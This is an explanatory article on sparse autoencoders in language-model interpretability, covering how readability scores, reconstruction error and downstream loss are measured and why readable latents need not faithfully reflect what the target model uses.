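# Readability and faithfulness in interpretability models

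## What an interpretability model is and how people act on it

A neural network computes with long lists of unlabeled numbers. An interpretability model is a second model that researchers train to restate those numbers in units people can read. The network under study is called the target model. The usual interpretability model is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites each list as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. People read these units to learn what the target model represents and edit the target model through them to change its behavior, but a unit that is useful for reading may work poorly for editing.

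SAEs entered language-model research in 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) applied them to small open models, and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied them to a one-layer transformer. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic.

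### Activations, and why single neurons mislead

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer then computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Bricken and colleagues studied an activation with 512 entries, one per neuron, in a one-layer transformer. An activation is a point in a space with one axis per entry, and a direction in that space is a fixed mixture of entries.

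Reading an activation one neuron at a time often fails because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and one in an image model that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic. Other neurons have a single clear meaning, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that both kinds can occur in the same layer.

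The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features (properties it tracks, such as "this text is in Arabic script") than it has neurons. Each feature has its own direction. A space with 512 axes has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more at nearly right angles, and the small overlaps do little harm if only a few features are present at once. Each feature then spreads over many neurons. The direction that Bricken and colleagues found for Arabic script gives 27 neurons a weight of at least 0.1. They found only one neuron with any Arabic script among the twenty examples that activated it most strongly, and only one of those twenty was in Arabic script.

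Superposition may not be the only reason a neuron responds to several features. Bricken and colleagues consider a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly and otherwise guesses among three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.7. Ordinary training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two features, because it gives the lower loss.

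### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are directions and only a few are present at a time, one can search for a large set of directions such that every activation is roughly a sum of a few of them. An SAE is a small, separate network that does this using the target model's activations, without changing that model's weights.

The first half is the encoder. It takes the activation x and computes, for each of its units, a weighted sum of the entries of x plus an offset, then sets negative results to zero:

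z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

The units are latents, and most entries of z are zero for any given token. The second half is the decoder. Every latent i has a direction dᵢ, a list as long as the activation itself, and the decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's value and adds the results to a constant b:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

The sum x̂ is the reconstruction, and the directions together form the dictionary. The difference e = x − x̂ is the reconstruction error. Many papers use "feature" both for a latent and for the property of the network that the latent should capture. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses separate words for the two, which is useful because a latent can fail to match any feature.

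Dictionaries are large. The one Bricken and colleagues studied most had 4,096 latents for 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues trained three, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, and on average fewer than 300 latents in each were active on a token. So many values can be recovered from a much shorter list of activations only because nearly all of them are zero. Stronger search methods exist, but Bricken and colleagues worried that these might extract features the target model cannot use, so they considered an encoder about as simple as the model's own layers safer.

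This procedure does not name the latents, so researchers look at the text on which a latent fires most strongly and write a description, or have a language model write one. Automated readability scores then measure how well the description predicts firing. Bricken and colleagues found a latent that closely matched its description, "Arabic script". Arabic script made up 0.13% of training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active.

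### What training rewards

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make one quantity small, the squared reconstruction error plus a price for active latents. In the form that the early papers used, the price is proportional to the latents' total size, the L1 norm:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_m|)

The number λ sets how much sparsity is worth in units of error. A later form charges for the number of active latents, whatever their size:

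‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of nonzero zᵢ)

The average of that count over tokens is L0. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) explains that L1 also penalises the size of latents that should be active, which harms reconstruction. Halving a latent's value and doubling the length of its direction halves the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction, so designers must fix the lengths of the directions or include them in the penalty. Penalising the count avoids both problems but makes training harder, because a small change in a latent usually doesn't change the count and so provides no gradient. *Jumping Ahead* and Gemma Scope address this with a learned threshold for each latent and an approximate gradient. TopK instead drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest latents. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe it as common in recent work.

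A two-dimensional example shows how penalizing active latents can make an SAE omit part of an activation. Suppose the activation is (3, 1), the two latents have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each active latent adds a penalty of λ to the squared error. With both latents active, at values 3 and 1, the error is zero and the total is 2λ. Dropping the second latent leaves the reconstruction (3, 0), with a squared error of 1 and a total of 1 + λ. This is the lowest total when λ is between 1 and 9. Above 9, dropping the first latent as well gives a lower total. Between 1 and 9, the SAE has a single active latent, and its reconstruction omits the 1 in the second coordinate, which is still present in the target model.

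The L1 penalty also shrinks the first latent. If a latent's true value is a, its best value under the penalty is a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. At λ = 2, the second latent is zero and the first is 2 instead of 3.

How much the lost 1 matters depends on how later layers use it, which the training objective doesn't measure. Squared error weighs an entry by its size. If a later layer multiplies the first entry by one and the second by ten, the 3 that training kept contributes 3 to the result, and the 1 it discarded contributes 10.

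### Ablation, steering and patching

An intervention is a deliberate change to an activation while the target model runs. The experimenter runs the model up to a chosen layer, changes the activation there, and lets the remaining layers run on the result. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, distinguish three ways to intervene on a latent.

Ablation tests what a latent contributes by setting it to zero or to a reference average. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated a latent that fires on apostrophes, it weakened the model's prediction of "s" as the next token more than any other, as one would expect from words like "let's".

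Steering adds a multiple of the latent's direction, x′ = x + αdᵢ, whether or not the latent was active. Clamping, a related method, fixes the latent at a chosen value, often far above any it reaches on its own. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a reissue of the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, includes the best-known case. When the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge was clamped to ten times its maximum, the model began to identify itself as the bridge.

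Patching replaces a latent's value with its value from a run on another prompt. Cunningham and colleagues ran a model on sentences in which Alice gives something to Bob, and again with Vanessa in Bob's place. They copied selected latents from the second run into the first and measured how close the predictions came to those for the Vanessa sentence. To change the predictions by a given amount, they had to patch fewer latents than principal components, which are directions found by a standard statistical method.

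These edits test different things, so some studies use more than one. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) compares zero ablation, mean ablation and upward steering on the same multiple-choice prompts. Experimenters also have to decide where to apply an edit. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) steers at every token except the first. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) works with images and edits only the smallest set of patches that holds at least 80% of the latent's total activation.

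### What happens to the reconstruction error

An edit made through an SAE has to do something with the part of the activation that the SAE failed to capture. One convention decodes the edited latents and puts the result in place of the activation, which discards the error. The other keeps the original activation and adds only the change that the edit makes, x′ = x + D(z′ − z), where D holds the directions and z′ the edited latents. Take the activation (3, 1) again, with an SAE that reports only the first latent, at 3:

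| Edit to the first latent | Error kept | Error discarded |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | (3, 0) |
| Ablation to zero | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Ablation to an average of 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Steering by +2 | (5, 1) | (5, 0) |
| Patching in a value of 4 | (4, 1) | (4, 0) |

Discarding the SAE's error changes the target model before anyone edits anything, so a later difference in behaviour may come from the missing error rather than from the edit. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) discards the error. *From Activation to Intervention* keeps it to avoid this problem, as do Guo and colleagues. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) uses full replacement to judge how good the SAE is, but keeps the error when it edits particular latents to test them.

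Keeping the error is the better default, but it can make a weak ablation effect hard to interpret. With an L1 penalty of λ = 2, the first latent is 2 where the activation holds 3. Ablating the latent then gives (1, 1), so a third of what it represents remains in the error. A weak effect could mean that the latent hardly matters or that the SAE underestimated it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, points out that keeping the error does not ensure that the edited activation stays within the range the target model normally produces.

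### Four claims about a latent

A researcher who shows a labelled latent and then steers with it is relying on four claims:

1. The latent is readable: a short description predicts when it is active.
2. The latents rebuild the activation: their sum comes close to the original.
3. The latent causes what its label says: intervening on it changes behaviour in the way the description implies.
4. People can steer with it: pushing on it produces the behaviour they want without spoiling the rest.

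Bricken and colleagues asked for something like the first three in 2023. Lamsiyah and colleagues make a similar four-part division and observe that the definitions don't guarantee that the outcomes will agree.

Readable latents can leave out much of the activation. In the two-number example, the surviving latent's label may be completely accurate and still describe nothing about the second number. The three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so their latents may leave up to 35% unexplained, however readable they are.

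A faithful reconstruction does not show which latents affect the model's output. An SAE learns only from activations, and Bricken and colleagues warn that its latents could reflect patterns in the text that the network does not use. Suppose λ is below 1, so that both latents are on and the reconstruction of (3, 1) is exact, but later layers use only the second entry. Ablating the first latent would then not change the output. Guo and colleagues give a real example, chosen after the fact as an illustration, in which Gemma-2-9B completes a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Ablating the latent that a statistical search ranked first for the task barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised it from 0.349 to 0.403, with an edit a quarter of the size.

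A latent can also have the effect its label implies and still be a poor way to control the model. When He and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B with a latent for refusal, refusals of unsafe requests on one test set rose from 68.5% to 95.0%, and refusals of safe requests rose from 3.2% to 51.6%. They wanted the model to refuse any request, so both increases count as success for them. Someone who wanted a model that refuses only harmful requests would find the same latent close to useless. Readability is also a weak guide to steering success. Across 90 SAEs, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, found a rank correlation of only about 0.30 between the two.

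Successful steering does not prove the earlier claims either. Lamsiyah and colleagues construct a model whose output is the sum of the second and third entries of its activation. Input A gives (2, 0, 1) and input B gives (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0, and the difference comes from the third entry. Patching from A into B along the direction (1, 1, 0) gives (1, 1, 0), which changes B's output to 1, the same as A's. But the patch takes its value from A's first entry, which does not affect the output, and changes the output through the second entry, which is 0 for both inputs. The third entry stays at 0. The edit therefore controls the output through a route that the model does not use for either input without the patch.

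## What readability scores measure

Dictionaries contain too many latents for people to check each one, so researchers usually have language models write the descriptions and test how well the descriptions predict when latents fire. The scores are often high, but a description can predict firing very well and still reveal little about the target model.

### How a judge model scores a latent

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used suite of SAE tests, measures readability in the usual way. A language model reads passages in which the latent fired and writes a description. A judge model then gets the description with a set of new, unmarked passages and predicts which ones make the latent fire. The latent's score is the share of correct predictions, and the SAE's score is the average over a sample of its latents.

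The score depends heavily on the mix of passages in the test. Wang and colleagues, who used SAEBench, report that each of its passages is 21 tokens long. The description is based on ten passages around the latent's strongest firings and five around weaker ones. The test has 14 passages: two with the strongest firings, two with weaker ones, and ten random ones.

Suppose a latent fires strongly on the Golden Gate Bridge and weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. A judge uses a description of the latent to predict whether it fires on each of 14 passages: two where it fires strongly, two where it fires weakly, and ten random ones where it doesn't fire. If the description is useless and the judge always answers "does not fire", the judge still scores 10/14, or 71%. With the description "the Golden Gate Bridge", the judge also gets the two strong firings right and scores 12/14, or 86%, despite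 missing both weak ones. With "San Francisco landmarks", the judge gets all 14 right. "Famous landmarks" probably scores just as well, even though it is too broad, because ten random passages will rarely mention landmarks in other cities, such as the Eiffel Tower.

Other studies use other mixes. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, test each latent on 50 passages that make it fire and 50 that don't. If half of the firings are weak, the same descriptions score as follows:

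| Description | 4 of 14 passages fire | 50 of 100 passages fire |
|---|---|---|
| Useless (judge always answers "no") | 71% | 50% |
| "The Golden Gate Bridge" | 86% | 75% |
| "San Francisco landmarks" | 100% | 100% |
| "Famous landmarks" | about 100% | about 100% |

Readability scores are at least repeatable for a given test. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran SAEBench's version five times on one Gemma Scope SAE with different random seeds and got a mean of 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. But Chanin points out that a meaningless quantity can be repeatable too. Chanin checked several other SAE metrics against artificial activations built from known features, but couldn't check readability this way because artificial features have no text to describe. The differences in readability score between four close variants of one SAE design were also indistinguishable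 from the noise of retraining them.

### What a high score shows

A readability score measures only how well a description predicts when a latent fires. People may also take a high score to show that the target model represents what the description names, or that the model uses it.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) describes a case in which perfect prediction doesn't settle what a neuron represents. A model translates a sentence about a doctor into Spanish, which has to mark the doctor's gender, and one neuron makes it choose the masculine form. In the text that researchers use to study this neuron, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so "fires on doctors" and "fires on men" predict the neuron equally well. If it tracks doctors, the model infers gender from profession, which is a bias, whereas a neuron that tracks men may only express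 a gender that the sentence already gives. Sentences about women doctors would distinguish the two labels, but a test set drawn from the same text has none.

Better test sentences still wouldn't show whether the model uses a latent, because scoring doesn't involve changing an activation or checking the target model's output. Lee and colleagues describe a stricter standard in mechanistic interpretability, where a method is faithful if it picks out features with a causal link to the model's behaviour, and researchers verify that link by intervening.

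The word "faithful" comes from an older debate about explanations. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg called an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Reading an explanation is enough to judge its plausibility but not its faithfulness.

A readability score is somewhat stricter than a judgement of plausibility, since a convincing description still fails if it predicts badly. But the score tests a claim about a latent in the SAE, so a description can be entirely true of the latent and still be an unfaithful account of the target model.

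### Single tokens and strongest activations

Some latents fire on a single token, such as the word "nature", wherever it appears. The judge only has to look for the word, so these latents are very easy to score well on. Their descriptions are true, but the word is already in the input, and detecting it doesn't require anything the target model learned to compute.

A description can also fit only a latent's strongest activations, as "the Golden Gate Bridge" did above. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues checked for this by rescoring their descriptions on random text alone. They concluded that testing on top activations did not explain their latents' high scores. They also noted that the check probably understates how well sparse latents do against other methods, because sparse latents fire less often in random text. This is reassuring for the small models they studied, but it may not hold for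 other tests. On SAEBench's 14 passages, a description that misses every weak firing loses only 14 points out of 100.

### Dictionaries trained on random networks

A randomly initialised network has a language model's architecture but has learned nothing. If readability scores tracked learned features, they should be much lower for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on such a network than for one trained on a real language model.

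In 2023, Bricken and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from a trained one-layer model with SAEs from a random one and saw a clear difference. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the comparison on the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the finished models, on the same models before any training, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of matching mean and variance. In one version of these copies, they kept the learned embeddings, the vectors through which tokens enter the network. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector for every token, so a word had a different vector each time it appeared.

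Heap and colleagues scored 100 latents per SAE with fuzzing, a test from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). The judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks fall on tokens where the latent fires. They report the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one. Random guessing therefore scores 0.5 whatever the mix of passages, which removes the problem in the table above.

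In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones, which fits the earlier one-layer result.

Random networks may score well because they preserve structure that text already has. Suppose an input vector is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. A random weight matrix W turns it into

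Wx = (WD)z

The directions are new, but the same few entries of z are active, so an SAE can still find them. If one entry stands for the word "nature", some latent can fire on "nature" and get an accurate description. Real networks also have nonlinear steps, and in toy experiments Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks can make their inputs sparser. They leave open whether preserving or increasing sparsity matters more in transformers.

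Several interpretability researchers replied that the score was at fault, not SAEs. One contributor to the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* argued that SAEs on random networks still have single-token latents, which are the easiest to describe. Others recalled that Bricken and colleagues had found many single-token latents in their random one-layer model, along with latents that fired on arbitrary-looking pieces of LaTeX or code and made little sense.

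Measurements by Heap and colleagues support this reply. They calculated how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained models, but was generally smaller and did not grow in the random networks. They claim only that average readability fails to show anything extra that SAEs learn from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing extra.

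Karvonen and colleagues ran their own comparison on Pythia-1B and reported in March 2025 that SAEs on the trained model generally did significantly better on SAEBench's metrics, except on one test that ablates latents. They cautioned that most of these metrics are meant for comparing SAEs on the same model. Their result and the overlap that Heap and colleagues found come from different model sizes and scoring tests, so the two don't directly contradict each other. Even if trained models score higher on average, a high score for a single latent may only mean that the latent detects a word.

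### Partly random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model, Gemma-2-2B, and made part of the SAE random. In their "soft-frozen decoder", each latent's direction is random at first and must stay within about 37 degrees of where it started (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). In their "frozen encoder", the weights that determine when each latent fires stay random, and training adjusts only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

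The soft-frozen version had an average readability of 0.88 over 200 latents per SAE, against 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. It also came close on other measures: its best single latents detected labelled concepts with 69% accuracy, against 72% for the trained SAE, and it scored 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing facts through the latents. It explained 79% of the variance in the activations, against 85%. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current metrics can't certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features, which is a criticism of the metrics rather than of SAEs as such.

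The near-tie in readability is less damaging than it sounds, because the soft-frozen SAE's encoder, which determines when a latent fires, is fully trained. The SAE's directions aren't very random either. A direction of length 1 that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can have a component of length 0.6 at right angles to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and training can turn that component toward a useful target. The direction can therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with the target, whereas a random direction in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.02.

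The frozen encoder is a better test of readability, and it did much worse. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, on a test where always answering "no" gives 0.5. That share is still notable. With 73,728 latents, some random directions will line up with recognisable kinds of text.

A test that includes the target model's output can be harder for a random dictionary to pass. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* tests whether descriptions predict the effects of interventions, and includes an SAE with 131,072 random directions. The random latents had uninterpretable effects on the output even in late layers, where trained latents scored highest. The fact-editing test that Korznikov and colleagues used did not separate trained from random dictionaries in this way, perhaps because it trains a selection of latents to swap together and doesn't depend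 on any one latent's description.

Some readability metrics can distinguish trained SAEs from random baselines. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares trained SAEs for the image model CLIP with an untrained SAE and with random activations. The study's own scores, which match latents to labelled concepts in the images, dropped sharply for both baselines. One existing metric, MS, hardly changed across the three conditions, and another, CKNNA, ranked the untrained SAE above the trained ones.

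### Different dictionaries, same readable share

Readability can also stay the same when a dictionary changes a great deal. *Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) changes how an SAE's encoder detects features. A standard encoder takes the inner product of a latent's weights w with the activation x, which equals ‖w‖‖x‖cos(x, w). A longer activation therefore drives latents more strongly, whatever its direction. Most modern language models rescale activations before each layer uses them, so this length has little effect on later layers.

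Naihin and Stambler replaced the inner product with a score proportional to ‖x‖ᵃ cos(x, w) and let training choose a. At a = 1 the score behaves like the inner product, and at a = 0 it ignores length. Training settled on about 0.26 when all latents shared one value, and on an average of about 0.08 when each latent had its own. They compared three SAEs with 65,536 latents each, trained on Qwen3-8B:

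| | Standard | Shared a | Separate a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 77.0% | 76.9% | 77.1% |
| Accuracy of the best single latent on labelled concepts | 66.7% | 80.8% | 81.3% |
| Readable latents | 20.1% | 21.3% | 19.2% |

The new encoder made single latents much better at detecting labelled concepts but left the readable share almost unchanged. The cosine-scored dictionary had no match for 55,789 of the standard SAE's latents, and 86% of those latents' firings were on the longest quarter of the model's activation vectors. When Naihin and Stambler ablated the 500 latents most useful for detecting a concept, the intended effects were similar in both dictionaries, but the side effects were about 18 times as large with the standard SAE.

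A readable share of 20% can't be compared directly with averages of 0.84 or 0.90, because it is the fraction of latents that pass a threshold, not an average score. Naihin and Stambler count a latent as readable only if a judge given its description predicts its firing on unseen text with at least 50% accuracy. On SAEBench's 14 passages, a judge that always answers "no" would pass this threshold with 71%. Their test must be built differently, because their examples of unreadable latents score only 0 to 0.1. Their readable examples score 1.0 and are mostly simple: the word "you", the ending "-ly", and "the" directly after "and".

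The share of latents that count as readable also depends on the criterion and the SAE. Using a 1-to-5 rating scale, Naihin and Stambler found 37% to 40% of latents readable in one comparison and 80% to 82% in another, though those SAEs also differed in their training. In a smaller experiment using the 50% criterion, the readable share for standard SAEs fell from 53% with 10 active latents per token to 18% with 160.

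High published averages therefore don't mean that nearly all latents are readable. If a useless description scores 71%, the Gemma Scope SAE's average of 0.839 could come from a dictionary in which 44% of latents have perfect descriptions and 56% have useless ones. On the balanced test that Korznikov and colleagues used, where a useless description scores 50%, an average of 0.90 means that at most 20% of latents have useless descriptions.

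## Reconstruction error and downstream loss

Readable latents can still leave out much of an activation. To measure what is missing, researchers compare the SAE's output with the original activation. They also replace the activation with that output in the target model and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. An SAE can have a low reconstruction error and still make these predictions much worse.

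### Error in the activation

The squared error ‖x − x̂‖² depends on the scale of the activations, so papers usually report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the SAE with a constant guess. If x̄ is the average activation and the sums run over all tokens, then

FVE = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

Always guessing x̄ gives 0, and a perfect reconstruction gives 1.

Stefan Heimersheim, a researcher at Apollo Research, found that SAEBench and a popular software library instead computed the ratio for each token and then averaged the ratios. Suppose one token has a squared distance from the average of 100 and a squared error of 10, and another has a squared distance of 10 and a squared error of 5. The formula above gives 1 − 15/110, or 86%. Averaging the two ratios gives 1 − (0.1 + 0.5)/2, or 70%. The two versions rank SAEs similarly, but figures from different papers may not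 be comparable.

A method can also reach a fairly high FVE without finding any features that combine. Heimersheim sorted activations from Pythia-70M into 4,096 or 16,384 clusters and replaced each activation with the center of its cluster, which amounts to an SAE with one active latent per token. This explained 72% to 87% of the variance, about as much as basic SAEs with many active latents, though better SAEs exceed 90%. Heimersheim did not take the result as evidence for or against SAEs.

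### Error in the predictions

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its cross-entropy loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If L is the target model's normal loss and L_SAE is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, the downstream loss is the difference:

rise in loss = L_SAE − L

This difference depends only on the probability of the correct token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distributions. With p(t) as the original probability of token t and q(t) as its probability after the replacement,

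KL = Σ p(t) log (p(t)/q(t))

Suppose the next token is "Paris". The original model gives "Paris" 20% and "Lyon" 80%. With the SAE inserted, it gives "Paris" 20%, "Lyon" 10% and "Rome" 70%. The loss on this token hasn't changed, but the KL divergence is 0.8 ln 8, or about 1.7. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, prefers KL for this reason. One commenter replied that some differences in probability among wrong tokens may be noise that an SAE doesn't need to preserve.

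Many papers instead report "loss recovered", which compares the rise in loss with the damage from setting the whole activation to zero:

loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L) / (L_zero − L)

Suppose a target model has a loss of 2.0. Zeroing the activation raises the loss to 10.0, and inserting the SAE raises it to 2.4, so the SAE recovers 1 − 0.4/8, or 95%, of the loss. The score is high mainly because zeroing the activation does so much damage. If replacing the activation with its average gives a loss of 6.0, the same SAE recovers only 90% against that baseline, although the target model's predictions with the SAE are exactly the same.

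### How much training compute the gap is worth

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4. It recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zero ablation. They considered this figure misleading and proposed another measure, the training compute a language model would need to reach the same loss. With the SAE inserted, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

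Bushnaq argued in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that this gap is typical and that people outside the field rarely notice it. Loss falls very slowly as compute grows, so a small rise in loss can be equivalent to a large cut in training compute. Suppose loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, so that ten times the compute lowers it by 11%. In the invented case, the loss rises by a factor of 1.2, so the SAE that recovers 95% of the loss leaves the target model performing like one trained with about 1/38 of the compute (1.2²⁰ ≈ 38).

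Under the same rule, a given rise in loss corresponds to a larger drop in compute when the starting loss is lower. A rise from 4.5 to 5.0 corresponds to about 8 times less compute, and a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 to about 315 times less. Bushnaq guessed that most SAEs retain 1% to 10% of the model's effective compute, or less. These figures are for one SAE at one layer. Studying how latents at different layers interact requires several SAEs at once, which may raise the loss further.

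Leo Gao, the first author of the GPT-4 study, mostly agreed with Bushnaq but added that reconstruction is one of two things to improve. The other is whether an explanation gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a latent to fire. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, accepted the point but preferred to report the plain rise in loss because the right scaling curve is usually hard to find. He also guessed that SAEs could be useful despite a large loss of effective compute, and thought people should judge them more by their performance on practical tasks. Arthur Conmy, who had used loss recovered mainly for continuity with earlier work, objected that the compute measure takes a lot of resources to calculate because it requires the losses of smaller models.

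Nobody in this exchange argued that 95% recovered suggests little is missing. The participants disagreed more about how to use the compute figure, which gives a better sense of scale but doesn't identify what the SAE lost. A target model with an SAE inserted may fail on different text from a smaller model with the same average loss, so anyone studying one behavior still has to test that behavior.

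### Why the two errors come apart

The target model is sensitive to some directions and nearly indifferent to others. For a small reconstruction error, the change in loss is approximately

L(x̂) − L(x) ≈ g · (x̂ − x)

where g is the gradient, which gives the rate at which loss changes with each entry of the activation. Errors of (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same squared size. If g is (0.1, 2), the first raises the loss by about 0.1 and the second by about 2.

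FVE gives the most weight to directions in which activations vary most, whether or not later layers use them. Suppose an activation vector has two entries, the first with a variance of 99 and the second with a variance of 1. An SAE that reproduces the first exactly and always replaces the second with its average has an FVE of 99%, even if the model's next prediction depends entirely on the second.

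*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a small research log, gives a real example. In a middle layer of Pythia-410M, an SAE with eight active latents per token explained 96.1% of the variance, but inserting it raised the model's loss by about 76%. In the smaller Pythia-70M, a similar SAE explained only 80.7%, and the loss rose by 66%. The larger model's activations had about 18 times as much total variance, nearly all of it along a single direction, so an SAE could explain a high fraction of the variance mostly by reproducing that direction. Cosine similarity, which doesn't divide by the total variance, was lower for the larger model.

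The log is only weak evidence that larger models are harder to reconstruct. The confidence intervals for the two models overlapped, and each SAE trained on only 10 million tokens. With 50 million tokens, the rise in the smaller model's loss halved to 33%. In a separate test with 32 active latents and 100 million tokens, the larger model did slightly better than the smaller one. None of this affects the narrower point that predictions can be badly damaged even when FVE is 96%.

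Within one family of SAEs, squared reconstruction error and downstream loss often fall together. Gao and colleagues found a regular relationship between the two when they varied the dictionary size and kept the number of active latents fixed. The relationship did not carry over between designs, because TopK SAEs had a lower downstream loss than the alternatives at the same squared error. Squared error is therefore more useful for comparing sizes of one design than for choosing between designs.

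### What the error contains

If reconstruction errors were random noise, a random change of the same size should do about as much damage. In GPT-2 small, Gurnee replaced activations with either SAE reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the original. For SAEs on the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, the reconstructions produced 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random points. Rescaling the true activation to the length of its reconstruction had almost no effect, so shrinkage was not the cause.

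Random points may be too easy a comparison, as Gurnee recognized. If activations have 1,000 dimensions and 500 of them don't affect the model's output, a random change puts about half of its squared size into directions that make no difference, while an SAE's error may lie mostly in the directions that matter. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) summarizes later studies that replaced the random direction with the difference between two real activations. The gap then disappeared. SAE errors are therefore more harmful than arbitrary noise, but apparently no more harmful than other changes in the directions activations normally vary along.

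Engels and colleagues also tried to predict an SAE's error x − x̂ from the activation x, by finding the single matrix B that brought Bx as close as possible to the error. If an SAE always drops the second entry of a two-entry activation, its error is (0, x₂), which a matrix can reproduce exactly, but no single matrix can reproduce the error if the SAE drops that entry only when it is small. Across SAEs for two Gemma 2 models, the best matrix explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error.

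The predictable part of the error probably includes features that the dictionary has not yet learned, which a larger dictionary could add. The unpredictable part looks harder to remove. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, its size stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, as long as the number of active latents was fixed. A new SAE trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the predictable part, and its latents were about five percentage points less readable. A stronger method for choosing which latents to activate hardly reduced the unpredictable part.

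Both parts of the reconstruction error affect the target model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added each part back to the reconstruction, the loss fell roughly in proportion to that part's size. Someone who reads only the latents therefore misses information the model uses, and some of it may stay missing however large the dictionary becomes.

### Training on the model's output

One remedy is to train the SAE on what the target model does with the reconstruction. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replaced squared error with the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without the SAE. They kept the L1 penalty on latents and left the target model's weights alone:

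KL(outputs with SAE, original outputs) + λ(|z₁| + … + |z_m|)

This objective has a weakness. A reconstruction could lead to the right output through computations that the target model doesn't normally perform. Braun and colleagues therefore trained another version that also penalized squared error at every later layer. They compared three SAEs from the same layer of GPT-2 small with similar downstream losses:

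| Training objective | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 69 | 26,000 | about 0.14 |
| KL only | 28 | 22,000 | about 0.14 |
| KL and later layers | 37 | 15,000 | about 0.12 |

At the same number of active latents, both end-to-end versions increased the loss by less than 45% of the standard SAE's increase. Giving the standard SAE a larger dictionary or more training data did not noticeably narrow the gap. This suggests that training on squared error caused the standard SAE to use latents for patterns that matter little for the model's predictions.

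As expected, the KL-only version's reconstructions led to much larger errors in later layers, and retraining it from a different random start produced quite different latents. Adding the penalty on later layers largely fixed both problems but required a few more active latents per token.

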